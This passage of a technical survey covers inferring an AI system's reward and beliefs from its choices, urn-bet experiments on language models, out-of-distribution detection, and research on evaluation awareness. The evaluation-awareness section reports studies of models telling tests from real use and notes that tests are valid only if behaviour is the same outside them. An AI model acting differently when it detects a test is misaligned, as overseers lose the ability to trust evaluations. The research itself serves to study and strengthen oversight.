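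### Simplicity does not separate preferences from planning

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot learn the behavioural model and the reward together by choosing the simplest pair that fits. Skalse and Abate summarize this result as showing that a preference for joint simplicity always admits degenerate solutions.

Let a planner m be any procedure that turns a reward R into a policy, so that m(R) = π. The planner covers everything about the agent except its reward, including its beliefs, its set of priors and its decision rule. Three other pairs produce the same policy:

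- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π would take and 0 for any other;
- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that does what m would do with the opposite reward, paired with −R.

The last pair describes an agent that consistently works against its own preferences.

Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Running the planner m on the reward R in the true pair (m, R) produces the policy π, so K(π) ≤ K(m, R) + c for some constant c. A short program can also build either of the first two pairs from the policy, so each has complexity at most K(π) + c′ for some constant c′. Neither pair can therefore be more complex than the true one by more than c + c′, however complicated the agent is. Reversing two signs turns the true pair into the last one, so the last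 pair is also about as simple as the true one.

The argument shows that we can't rely on simplicity to rule out degenerate pairs, though it doesn't prove that a degenerate pair is always the simplest. More observations of the same policy don't help, because every pair fits them perfectly. The observer needs some assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from the policy. For example, an engineer might know from the training procedure that the cue system minimizes worst-case loss over a stated set of distributions. That would rule out a planner that ignores its reward, although the engineer would still have to check that training worked as intended.

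### Why a maxmin policy can look Bayesian

Even if the observer knows the reward, a policy chosen by maxmin expected utility can be identical to one chosen with a single prior. Suppose there are finitely many acts and states, the set C of priors is closed and convex, and the system can randomize over acts. The minimax theorem then states that

max over f of min over P in C of E_P(f) = min over P in C of max over f of E_P(f).

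Call this common value v. Let f* be a maxmin choice, and let P* be a prior that attains the minimum on the right. P* is a least favourable prior, meaning that the highest expected utility any available act can achieve is no greater under P* than under any other prior in C. The expected utility of f* under P* is at least v, because f* guarantees at least v under every prior in C, and at most v, because no act has expected utility above v under P*. So f* is a best act under P*, and an expected-utility maximizer with the single prior P* could choose it.

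In the cue example, where p ranges from 0.3 to 0.95, both options earn least at p = 0.3, which makes that the least favourable prior. An observer who assumes the system has a single prior can conclude that it believes the correlation usually fails.

But the least favourable prior depends on the available options. Suppose the menu also includes acting against the cue, which pays 10 only if the correlation fails. The best option's expected payoff is now lowest at p = 5/11 (about 0.45). The maxmin policy acts against the cue with probability 1/11 and otherwise relies on the stable feature, which gives an expected payoff of 5.45 whether or not the correlation holds. This policy is also optimal for a Bayesian with p = 5/11, who is indifferent between the two options. A Bayesian with p = 0.3 would always act against the cue, so choices from this menu distinguish the cautious system from the pessimistic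 one, as bets against the correlation do.

The equivalence also depends on randomization. Suppose the options are a bet that pays 10 if the correlation holds, a bet that pays 10 if it fails, and a sure 4. A maxmin system that can't randomize takes the sure 4, because the bets are worth only 3 and 0.5 in the worst case. No single prior explains this choice, because at every p at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more. If the system could randomize, it would toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, which gives an expected payoff of 5 whether or not the correlation holds.

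The theorem covers whole policies as well as single choices, because a plan for responding to every possible observation is itself an act. If the system chooses its plan in advance by maxmin, even its reactions to new data can look like Bayesian updating. A system that instead updates every prior and chooses again after each observation can do something no Bayesian would, which is pay to abandon its own plan. A maxmin agent would do this with Ellsberg's urn on learning that the marble is not yellow.

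For distributionally robust optimization, the result means that a model trained against the worst distribution in a set can produce the same outputs as a model trained in the ordinary way on a single unfavourable distribution. When it does, an observer cannot tell from the outputs alone which procedure the designer used.

### Behaviour in several environments

Observing the same agent under different dynamics can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. Amin and Singh separate the ambiguity that experiments can resolve from the ambiguity they can't. If R lists the reward for each state, then αR + c produces the same behaviour as R in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 differ only in units from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is zero everywhere.

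Apart from these exceptions, the right experiments can identify the reward. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step is close to the best strategy. Their theory assumes the agent behaves optimally in each environment, so the agent must know the new dynamics.

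If an agent's choices are partly random, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its reward up to a constant. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved this in 2021 for environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate note that the result assumes a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose reward depends only on the state and action. In one environment, the candidate rewards differ from the true one by a shaping term based on that environment's transition probabilities. A reward that fits both environments must differ from the true one by a term that is a shaping term for each, and if the transition probabilities are different enough, that term can only be a constant.

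The cue example allows a similar calculation. Let D₁ be the cue's payoff minus the stable feature's when the correlation holds, and D₀ the same difference when it fails. An observer who watches the system with σ = 1 can recover a difference in expected payoffs of 3.1 at p = 0.9 and of −2.3 at p = 0.3. This gives two equations:

0.9D₁ + 0.1D₀ = 3.1 and 0.3D₁ + 0.7D₀ = −2.3.

Their solution is D₁ = 4 and D₀ = −5, which matches the payoffs in the example. The observer has now ruled out a reward for using the cue itself.

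This conclusion assumes that the system knows p in both environments. Economists call this assumption rational expectations: an agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If the system doesn't notice the shift and still acts on p = 0.9, the observer finds a difference of 3.1 in both environments and calculates D₁ = D₀ = 3.1, as if the system were rewarded for using the cue whether or not the correlation held. The mistaken belief would look like goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal after a shift. The assumption that makes the reward identifiable is therefore likely to fail when a designer most needs to identify the reward.

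An alternative is to fix the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust explain that this identifies all the other rewards if the observer knows T and β. For example, researchers studying readers of serialized fiction assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. For the cue system, the fixed action might be to hand the case to a doctor. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions when the dynamics change.

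### Recovering beliefs from a known reward

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' choices of where to serve then reveal how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

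Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it, or a random mixture of such interventions. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

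- the observer knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment, and these variables include all common causes;
- the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility;
- the best decision depends on the distribution of the environment;
- the agent's policy has low regret under every shift of this kind.

Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy under the actual shifted distribution. Optimal policies determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that influence utility, except in finely tuned environments that have probability zero under any smooth distribution over the parameters. If the regret is at most δ, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

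The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an observer knows the payoffs in the cue example and wants to learn the probability p that the correlation holds with a new scanner. The observer tells the system that the new scanner will be used with probability q, and that otherwise someone will force the correlation to fail. The correlation then holds with probability qp. An optimal system relies on the cue when qp is above 5/9, so if it switches at q = 0.617, the observer can calculate that p = 5/(9 × 0.617), or about 0.9. If the system relies on the stable feature even at q = 1, the observer repeats the test with the correlation forced to hold instead of fail, and solves a similar equation.

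A system with some regret can switch too early or too late. If its regret can be as large as 0.5, the estimate of p can be anywhere from about 0.82 to 1. To recover the whole graph, the observer fixes all variables except one and uses switching points to find that variable's distribution. If the distribution changes when the observer fixes another variable at a different value, the other variable is a direct cause of the first. The procedure begins with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes.

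Richens and Everitt tested a simple version on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The algorithm used only data on how a simulated agent's decisions changed under interventions. When the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions, the algorithm found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test supports the mathematics in a very small case, where the algorithm was given the utility function and could apply any intervention it needed.

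The theorem also limits what a learner can achieve from training data. Suppose the data determine the joint distribution of an image feature and a diagnosis, but not which one causes the other. The two causal directions are shift hypotheses that fit the data equally well but imply different effects of interventions. If an algorithm could use these data alone to guarantee low regret under all the interventions, an observer could infer the causal direction from its policies, even though the data don't contain that information. No algorithm can therefore give that guarantee without further data or assumptions, so the designer has a reason to keep both hypotheses in the set.

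The theorem may not apply to a system that acts on such a set. If the system from the table keeps choosing the stable feature when p is 0.9, its regret is 3.1. The switching-point procedure would then return p = 0.3, the worst prior in the system's set, instead of the true probability. The theorem therefore provides a model of the environment only when the agent's caution adds little regret.

Even when the theorem applies, it establishes only that the policy contains the same information as a causal model, not where a network stores that information or whether the network uses it in a form that people would recognize as a model. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment. In 2025, Richens and other researchers published a related theorem showing that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned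 a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its policy.

### Choosing what to assume

Research on causal models assumes the reward and recovers beliefs, while most inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. Both also assume a decision rule. The designer of an AI system knows the training reward, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that matched that reward on the training data. The designer may also know the deployment distribution, but the system's beliefs may still reflect the training distribution.

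A designer who controls the test environment can investigate these unknowns one at a time. In a simulation, the designer can state the probability that the correlation holds and vary it from 0.3 to 0.9. If the system accepts the stated odds, its choices reveal the payoff differences of 4 and −5 without any assumption about what it believes at the clinic. The designer can then return to the clinic, where the odds are unstated, and add options such as acting against the cue to see whether one prior explains all the choices. This works only if the system pursues the same reward in both settings, which its choices in the simulation can't establish.

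## Choice experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to test language models on the kinds of bets that identification theory analyses. An experimenter describes a bet in a prompt and records which option the model outputs. Most of these experiments copy earlier ones on people, with hypothetical payoffs.

### Known and unknown urns

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered openly available versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 a choice between two urns. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one version of the prompt, the first urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second holds 50 balls in an unspecified ratio of red to black. Either urn pays $30 for a red ball and nothing for a black one. The researchers varied the prize and wording and randomized the order of the options.

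Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. Tak and colleagues describe this preference as far stronger than is typical of people. One version of Olmo3 appeared neutral, but it was mostly following the order of the options. The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the number of trials for this task. The researchers set each model to always output its most probable next word, so repeating a prompt would give the same answer, and the rates only measure how answers vary across prompts.

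These choices are compatible with expected utility, because both urns pay only on red. A model with a single prior that gives red a 49% chance in the unknown urn would value the known urn at $15 and the unknown urn at $14.70, so it would always pick the known urn. Ellsberg's argument needs a second choice, in which the urns pay on black. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn both times would have to give red and black each a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

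Letting the chooser pick the colour would also solve the problem. With two colours, at least one has a probability of 1/2 or more, so an expected-utility maximizer would never strictly prefer the known urn. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026) let people pick the colour in some of the urn tasks in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*.

The test also doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Kratochvíl and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay to enter each lottery, across 4,486 decisions. With a language model, an experimenter could raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switches. A model that picks the known urn only to break a tie would switch at $31. A maxmin agent that considers every chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7 would switch only above $50.

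Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by inducing sadness, which had reduced ambiguity aversion in people in earlier experiments. They either told the model to act sad or added a vector associated with sad text to its internal activations. The vector made Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3 choose the known urn less often. In Qwen3-4B, a larger vector lowered the rate further, while the instruction left it close to 100%. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were erratic.

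Tak and colleagues interpret the lower rates as the model moving towards ambiguity neutrality. But a model that ignores the urns also chooses the known one about half the time, as Olmo3 did when it followed the order of the options. In a separate task with known odds, large vectors made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected payoffs, so some of the change may be a loss of competence. However, the urn choices still varied regularly with the size of the prize, which is evidence against that explanation. A simple control would be to offer the steered model a known urn with a clearly larger prize, which an ambiguity-neutral agent would always choose.

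### Ambiguity among other biases

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included ambiguity in a broader set of psychological questions they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither, using expected utility as the standard for rational preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six questions about preferences, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, by contrast, larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers.

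Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make the models' preferences more human-like. But a total over six questions doesn't establish how ambiguity aversion in particular changes with model size. The classification also counts an ambiguity-averse answer as a bias, whereas someone who accepts the axioms of maxmin expected utility would call it rational.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

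How often an agent chooses the known urn depends on how much more it values that urn and on how reliably it picks the option it values more. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) develops a way to estimate this reliability using the softmax choice model, a rule for partly random choices that is also used in inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, the probability of choosing option r is proportional to e^(kV(r)), where V(r) is the value of r to the agent and a higher k means more reliable choices.

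V(r) is the expected utility of the option under the agent's own beliefs, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The agent chooses at random when the sensitivity parameter k is zero, and becomes certain to choose the best option as k grows. In the cue example with p = 0.9, an agent with k = 2 picks the cue only about 65% of the time. A high k doesn't mean the agent's beliefs are accurate or that its goals are good.

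Beliefs and utilities are harder to estimate than k because they affect choices only through V. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the option's expected utility is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the middle outcome has a utility of 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Other options can help separate these explanations, since the same utilities must fit every choice, but the remaining combinations of beliefs and utilities may still predict nearly the same choices.

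Helzner tested this with simulated agents whose true parameters were known. In 50 simulations, the 90% intervals for k contained the true value 45 times. The estimates of beliefs and utilities remained imprecise, even though the options in that design differed enough to determine the beliefs in principle, at least locally, given k and the utilities.

Bets with known odds make the utilities identifiable, because the agent's beliefs don't affect the value of such bets. But identifiability only guarantees a precise answer with unlimited data. In 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 choices under uncertainty with a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 choices between bets with known odds. The mixture narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only about 0.8%. By contrast, increasing the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 reduced the error in k by about 27%.

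### The test on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. The models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation in one task and chose among urn gambles with different degrees of ambiguity in the other. Each task had 30 items, and each choice offered two to four of them. Helzner collected about 300 choices for each model and task at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is.

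The analysis found evidence that temperature systematically affects k in two of the four combinations of model and task. The other two results were inconclusive, so they do not show that temperature has no effect. Helzner presents the experiment as an illustration of the method and warns against using k to rank the models by rationality.

More choices among the same items would not have revealed the models' beliefs. Each model first wrote an assessment of every item, and Helzner converted these texts into 32 numerical features. The description of beliefs based on these features had 64 free parameters for the insurance task and 96 for the urns, but 30 items provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility.

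As Helzner points out, the experiment also doesn't test for ambiguity aversion, because the analysis assumes that the agent has a single prior. With so many features, the fitted model can give each gamble its own probabilities. An agent that values every gamble by its worst prior would therefore look like an expected-utility maximizer with pessimistic beliefs about the ambiguous gambles. Helzner notes that the smooth model of ambiguity could replace expected utility in the softmax formula fairly easily. Maxmin would be harder to fit, because taking a minimum creates kinks that the usual estimation algorithm handles badly.

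GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Bini and colleagues used models from the same period or earlier. Most of the models Tak and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading systems. These results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, especially since Bini and colleagues found that answers change with a model's size and version.

### Comparison with people

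A model can choose the known urn more often than people do without being more averse to ambiguity, if its choices are less noisy. In the portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, the typical subject was only mildly averse to ambiguity. Suppose an alpha-maxmin agent puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case and considers every mixture in the unknown urn possible. It values a bet on that urn at 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. Under a logit choice rule with sensitivity k, it chooses the known urn 62% of the time if k is 10 and 99% of the time if k is 100.

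This could explain much of the difference between people and models. When the odds were known, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected payoff, which implies a high k. It could therefore choose the known urn almost every time with only a mild aversion to ambiguity, or with none if it was breaking ties.

The human experiment is more informative because each subject chose among the three assets at many different prices. Suppose a subject buys more of the asset with known odds than of the cheaper ambiguous asset, even though the first costs more, and does so again after the two ambiguous assets swap prices. As with Ellsberg's urn, no single prior fits both choices, because it would have to give each ambiguous state a probability below 1/3, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

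Dembo and colleagues also measured how much money each subject wasted through inconsistent choices. A score of 0.9 means that removing the inconsistencies would require shrinking some budgets by 10%. When choices had to fit expected utility, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2% under weaker conditions that also allow for multiple priors. Choices under uncertainty fitted expected utility about as well as those of another group who knew all the odds, so ambiguity was not the only reason people departed from it. Researchers could give a language model the same budgets, and its scores would be easier to compare with human scores than its rate of choosing one urn would be.

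### Memorized text and prompt wording

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles, so the models' training data very probably includes them, along with the usual human answer. A model may choose the known urn because that answer often follows such a question in text. Tak and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of their results on a bargaining game, which is also widely discussed.

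Memorization doesn't lead models to reproduce every famous result, however. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. This effect is also a standard textbook topic, but Qwen3-4B did the opposite, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. Researchers could test the memorization explanation by putting the same bets in an unfamiliar setting, such as deliveries from two warehouses, and checking whether the preference remains.

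The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's answers. The example prompt labels the options "Known urn" and "Unknown urn", which alone might favour the first. In the selling task, telling Qwen3-4B that it wanted to get rid of the object lowered its average price from $5.17 to $3.84. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers modestly more rational. If a preference changes with the wording while the payoffs and the information about the odds stay the same, it is hard to treat that preference as a stable attitude to ambiguity.

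It is also unclear what a hypothetical payoff means to a language model. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", partly because it can't receive money. Models may also respond differently if they recognize that they are being tested.

### Testing uncertainty about the training data

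Even a well-controlled urn experiment concerns an urn described in the prompt, so the model can answer without using any information about its own training distribution. A system could avoid every urn with unknown odds and still rely on the scanner's mark in the cue example, because a medical image contains no statement that the odds are unknown.

A closer test would create the ambiguity through training. Researchers could train a model to choose between two diagnoses using cases where the mark and the look of the tissue always agree, then show it cases where they disagree. For each of these cases, they would apply the complementary-bet test, finding the sure payment that the model treats as equal to each of two bets, one paying 10 if the mark is right and the other paying 10 if it is wrong. If the two sure payments added up to less than 10, that would be a possible sign of ambiguity aversion.

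The researchers should repeat the procedure with a stated probability that the mark is right. If the payments then add up to 10, risk aversion and a general dislike of bets can't explain the earlier shortfall. They could also give the model checked cases from the new clinic. If the shortfall reflects uncertainty about the shift, it should generally shrink as the model sees more of them. Even then, bets on single cases would not distinguish a wide set of priors from a strong aversion to ambiguity.

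The test needs to include the diagnoses themselves, because a model's answers about bets may not depend on the same information as its ordinary decisions. The researchers could attach the payoffs from the cue example to the diagnoses, then compare the diagnoses with the bets. If the model bets against the mark but still follows it when making a diagnosis, the bets don't reveal the set of priors that guides its decisions.

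## Experiments on whether models recognize a shift

A deployed system has to recognize from its inputs that something has changed. Researchers have tested this ability mainly in image classifiers, where they call it out-of-distribution detection, and more recently in language models.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

One common detector measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. The features are the list of numbers z that a network computes just before it scores the classes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the steps.

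1. The designer computes the features of every training image, averages them within each class c to get μ_c, and estimates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages.
2. For a new image, the detector computes the squared distance to each class average, d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
3. It takes the smallest of these distances and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. The designer usually sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

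The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to departures in directions where features normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, a departure of 4 units adds 4 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second.

The method assumes that features follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every class. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption. On one set of unfamiliar images, the detector missed 31.3% with one network and 58.2% with another that classified familiar images slightly better. In the second network, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the assumption allows, and the detector tended to accept images with short vectors as familiar, whether or not they were. Dividing every feature vector by its length before the first step consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

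*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 15 sets of unfamiliar images. The classifiers had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table gives some results for one strong classifier.

| Unfamiliar images | Share missed by the best detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | ViM |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
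| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

The last set contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation data that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish labeled "electric ray". These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The table overstates how well a designer could expect a detector to do, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 for each set after seeing the results, while a designer has to pick one before knowing what the unfamiliar images will be.

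Models that match images with text can use a list of names for things outside the familiar classes and flag any image that resembles those names too closely. When the names were generated automatically, the best of these models missed about 51% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, compared with only 6% when it had the correct names. Its features were therefore good enough to separate the images, but the detector lacked information about which unfamiliar things would appear.

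### Why no detector works for every shift

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better detectors of this type cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its training classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two overlapped heavily. The distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random familiar image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

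Other detectors flag an image when the classifier is unsure of its label. They wrongly flag familiar images that are ambiguous and miss unfamiliar ones that the classifier labels confidently. Choosing the most useful feature directions improved the distance-based method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets.

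A detector that checks inputs one at a time and passes 95% of training inputs cannot catch every shift. If every deployment input falls inside the region it passes, it never raises an alarm, even if the deployment distribution is very different from the training distribution. For example, a clinic's images might all come from patients over 80, a small group in the training data. A test on a large batch of images could detect the change in proportions, but no single image would look unfamiliar.

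*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that it holds even if the learner may use any detection rule and the sample size it needs may depend on the distribution. Infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions fit the training inputs, however many the learner has seen.

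Stronger assumptions make detection possible. If the designer knows that every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, the detector can safely accept any input within τ of a training example, and it accepts more of the familiar inputs as the sample grows. If the designer also knows a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. But the training data cannot confirm that the gap exists, since they contain no unfamiliar inputs. The designer has to assume something about the possible shifts, as when choosing a set of priors.

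### Predictors that disagree outside the training data

Instead of only raising an alarm, a system can keep several predictors that fit the training data equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method that trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also learn to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled deployment inputs. The penalty for dependence between heads i and j is their mutual information,

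I(i, j) = Σ p(u, v) log[p(u, v)/(p(u)p(v))],

where the sum covers all pairs of predictions u and v, and p gives their frequencies on the deployment inputs. An optional further penalty keeps each head from giving the same label to every deployment input.

In a simplified medical example, the scanner's mark and diseased-looking tissue always occur together in training, and both match the diagnosis. Four rules fit these data perfectly.

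| Mark | Diseased tissue | In training | Follow the mark | Follow the tissue | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| yes | yes | yes | ill | ill | ill | ill |
| yes | no | no | ill | healthy | healthy | ill |
| no | yes | no | healthy | ill | healthy | ill |

Suppose all four kinds of image are equally common in deployment. Two heads that both follow the mark have a mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69. If one head requires both signs and the other accepts either, the value is about 0.08. If one follows the mark and the other follows the tissue, the value is zero, because neither prediction gives any information about the other. Training therefore favours this last pair. Rewarding disagreement would be less useful, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every image but rely on the same feature.

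The unlabelled images show where the two heads disagree, but not which one is right. Both heads fit the training data perfectly, so a likelihood cutoff keeps both. Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the images where the heads disagree most, then select the head that gets the most labels right. In the example, if one of the two rules is right, a single label on an image with the mark but healthy tissue identifies it. Labelling random images takes longer. If the heads disagree on 10% of deployment images, a random sample of 16 has about a 19% chance of including none of them.

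The pair of heads also leaves out possible rules, such as requiring both signs. If that rule is correct, each head is wrong on one kind of disputed image. The designer could find these mistakes with labels, but could not correct them by selecting either head. The designer can add more heads. In a simple two-dimensional task, 20 heads with straight decision boundaries covered the range of such boundaries that fitted the data, but covering every rule that a large network could learn is much harder.

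### Experiments on choosing a predictor

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs. In the training images, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the method reached 82.4% accuracy with two heads and 16 labels, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. With four labels, it did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled training data, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

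On a set of celebrity portraits where the misleading correlation was only partial, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method tuned for that measure reached 81.1%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the first method and a similar one, D-BAT, were highly sensitive to the network's architecture and pretraining. Whether the heads separate the mark from the tissue therefore depends partly on which features the network learns easily.

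Later work also used a few labels, but in a different way. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to the heads that best fit a small labelled sample from deployment, without retraining the network. This can help when no single head is right, although a weighted combination is still limited to what the heads have learned.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why a single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases need labels. A model that has learned a misleading feature can be confident and wrong on exactly the cases that would expose the mistake. The designer then labels uncertain cases that the model already gets right. In the medical example, a model that relies on the mark may be confident in its diagnosis when the tissue is healthy, but a second head that relies on the tissue would flag the case for the designer.

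Training data from several hospitals might identify the stable feature before deployment if the misleading correlation varies between hospitals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that without such variation between training environments, the stable features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. Data from a few hospitals with different correlations can therefore be more useful than data from many hospitals with the same one.

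### Test settings and real use

Researchers have often studied whether language models can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. This ability matters because a test is valid only if the model behaves the same way outside it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. They gave each transcript to a model with up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers classifying it as a test. They selected the questions separately for each model because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another.

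The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that open models' ability to detect evaluations increases with model size, following a power law.

Some of this ability may come from recognizing writing style. In a separate test, the identity of the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as closer to real use. Results also depended on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about their motivation, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. The deployment transcripts came from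 public sources and may not resemble a company's private traffic.

Asking a model directly doesn't reveal whether it would consider the question unprompted, so researchers also use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing activations along directions like those the probes use changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

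### Events after the training data end

Language models also face a shift over time. *Mind the Gap* (2021) reported that the language model Transformer-XL was up to 16% worse at predicting articles published in the two years after its training period. Worse predictions don't show that the model had any internal signal that the articles were new.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to detect facts that had changed since a model's training data ended, such as who holds an office. A probe could succeed at this by using the date in the question, since only questions about later years can concern a later change. With the date controlled for, the probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 across six models. Identical questions also produced opposite probe outputs in models with different training cutoffs, which suggests that the probes don't just detect which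 people or organizations are likely to change. A second probe distinguished answers that had once been true from invented ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

### Internal representations and sets of priors

These experiments provide good evidence that language models represent information about their context. They don't establish that a model has a set of priors about that context, because a probe's output is a single number. A probe could give the same output for a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to being in a test and for one that considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 possible.

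The complementary-bet test could distinguish the two models if the second used maxmin expected utility, but neither the probes nor the transcript questions include such bets. The share of questions answered "test" is not an interval of probabilities either, since the answers may disagree only because the questions are worded differently.

### What detection leaves open

A detector that looks for changes in the inputs misses a pure concept shift, and even when it correctly detects a shift, it may not identify which one occurred.

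In the cue example, suppose the detector flags 5% of images from the old scanner and 80% of images from a new one. The table compares four hypotheses, assuming that alarms on different images are independent. In the fourth, doctors have adopted a new diagnostic standard, so the mark no longer predicts the diagnosis, but the images are unchanged.

| Shift hypothesis | Correlation holds | Relative likelihood after one alarm | Relative likelihood after two images without an alarm |
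|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 0.06 | 1 |
| New scanner, mark still useful | 95% | 1 | 0.04 |
| New scanner, mark misleading | 30% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Same scanner, new standard | 30% | 0.06 | 1 |

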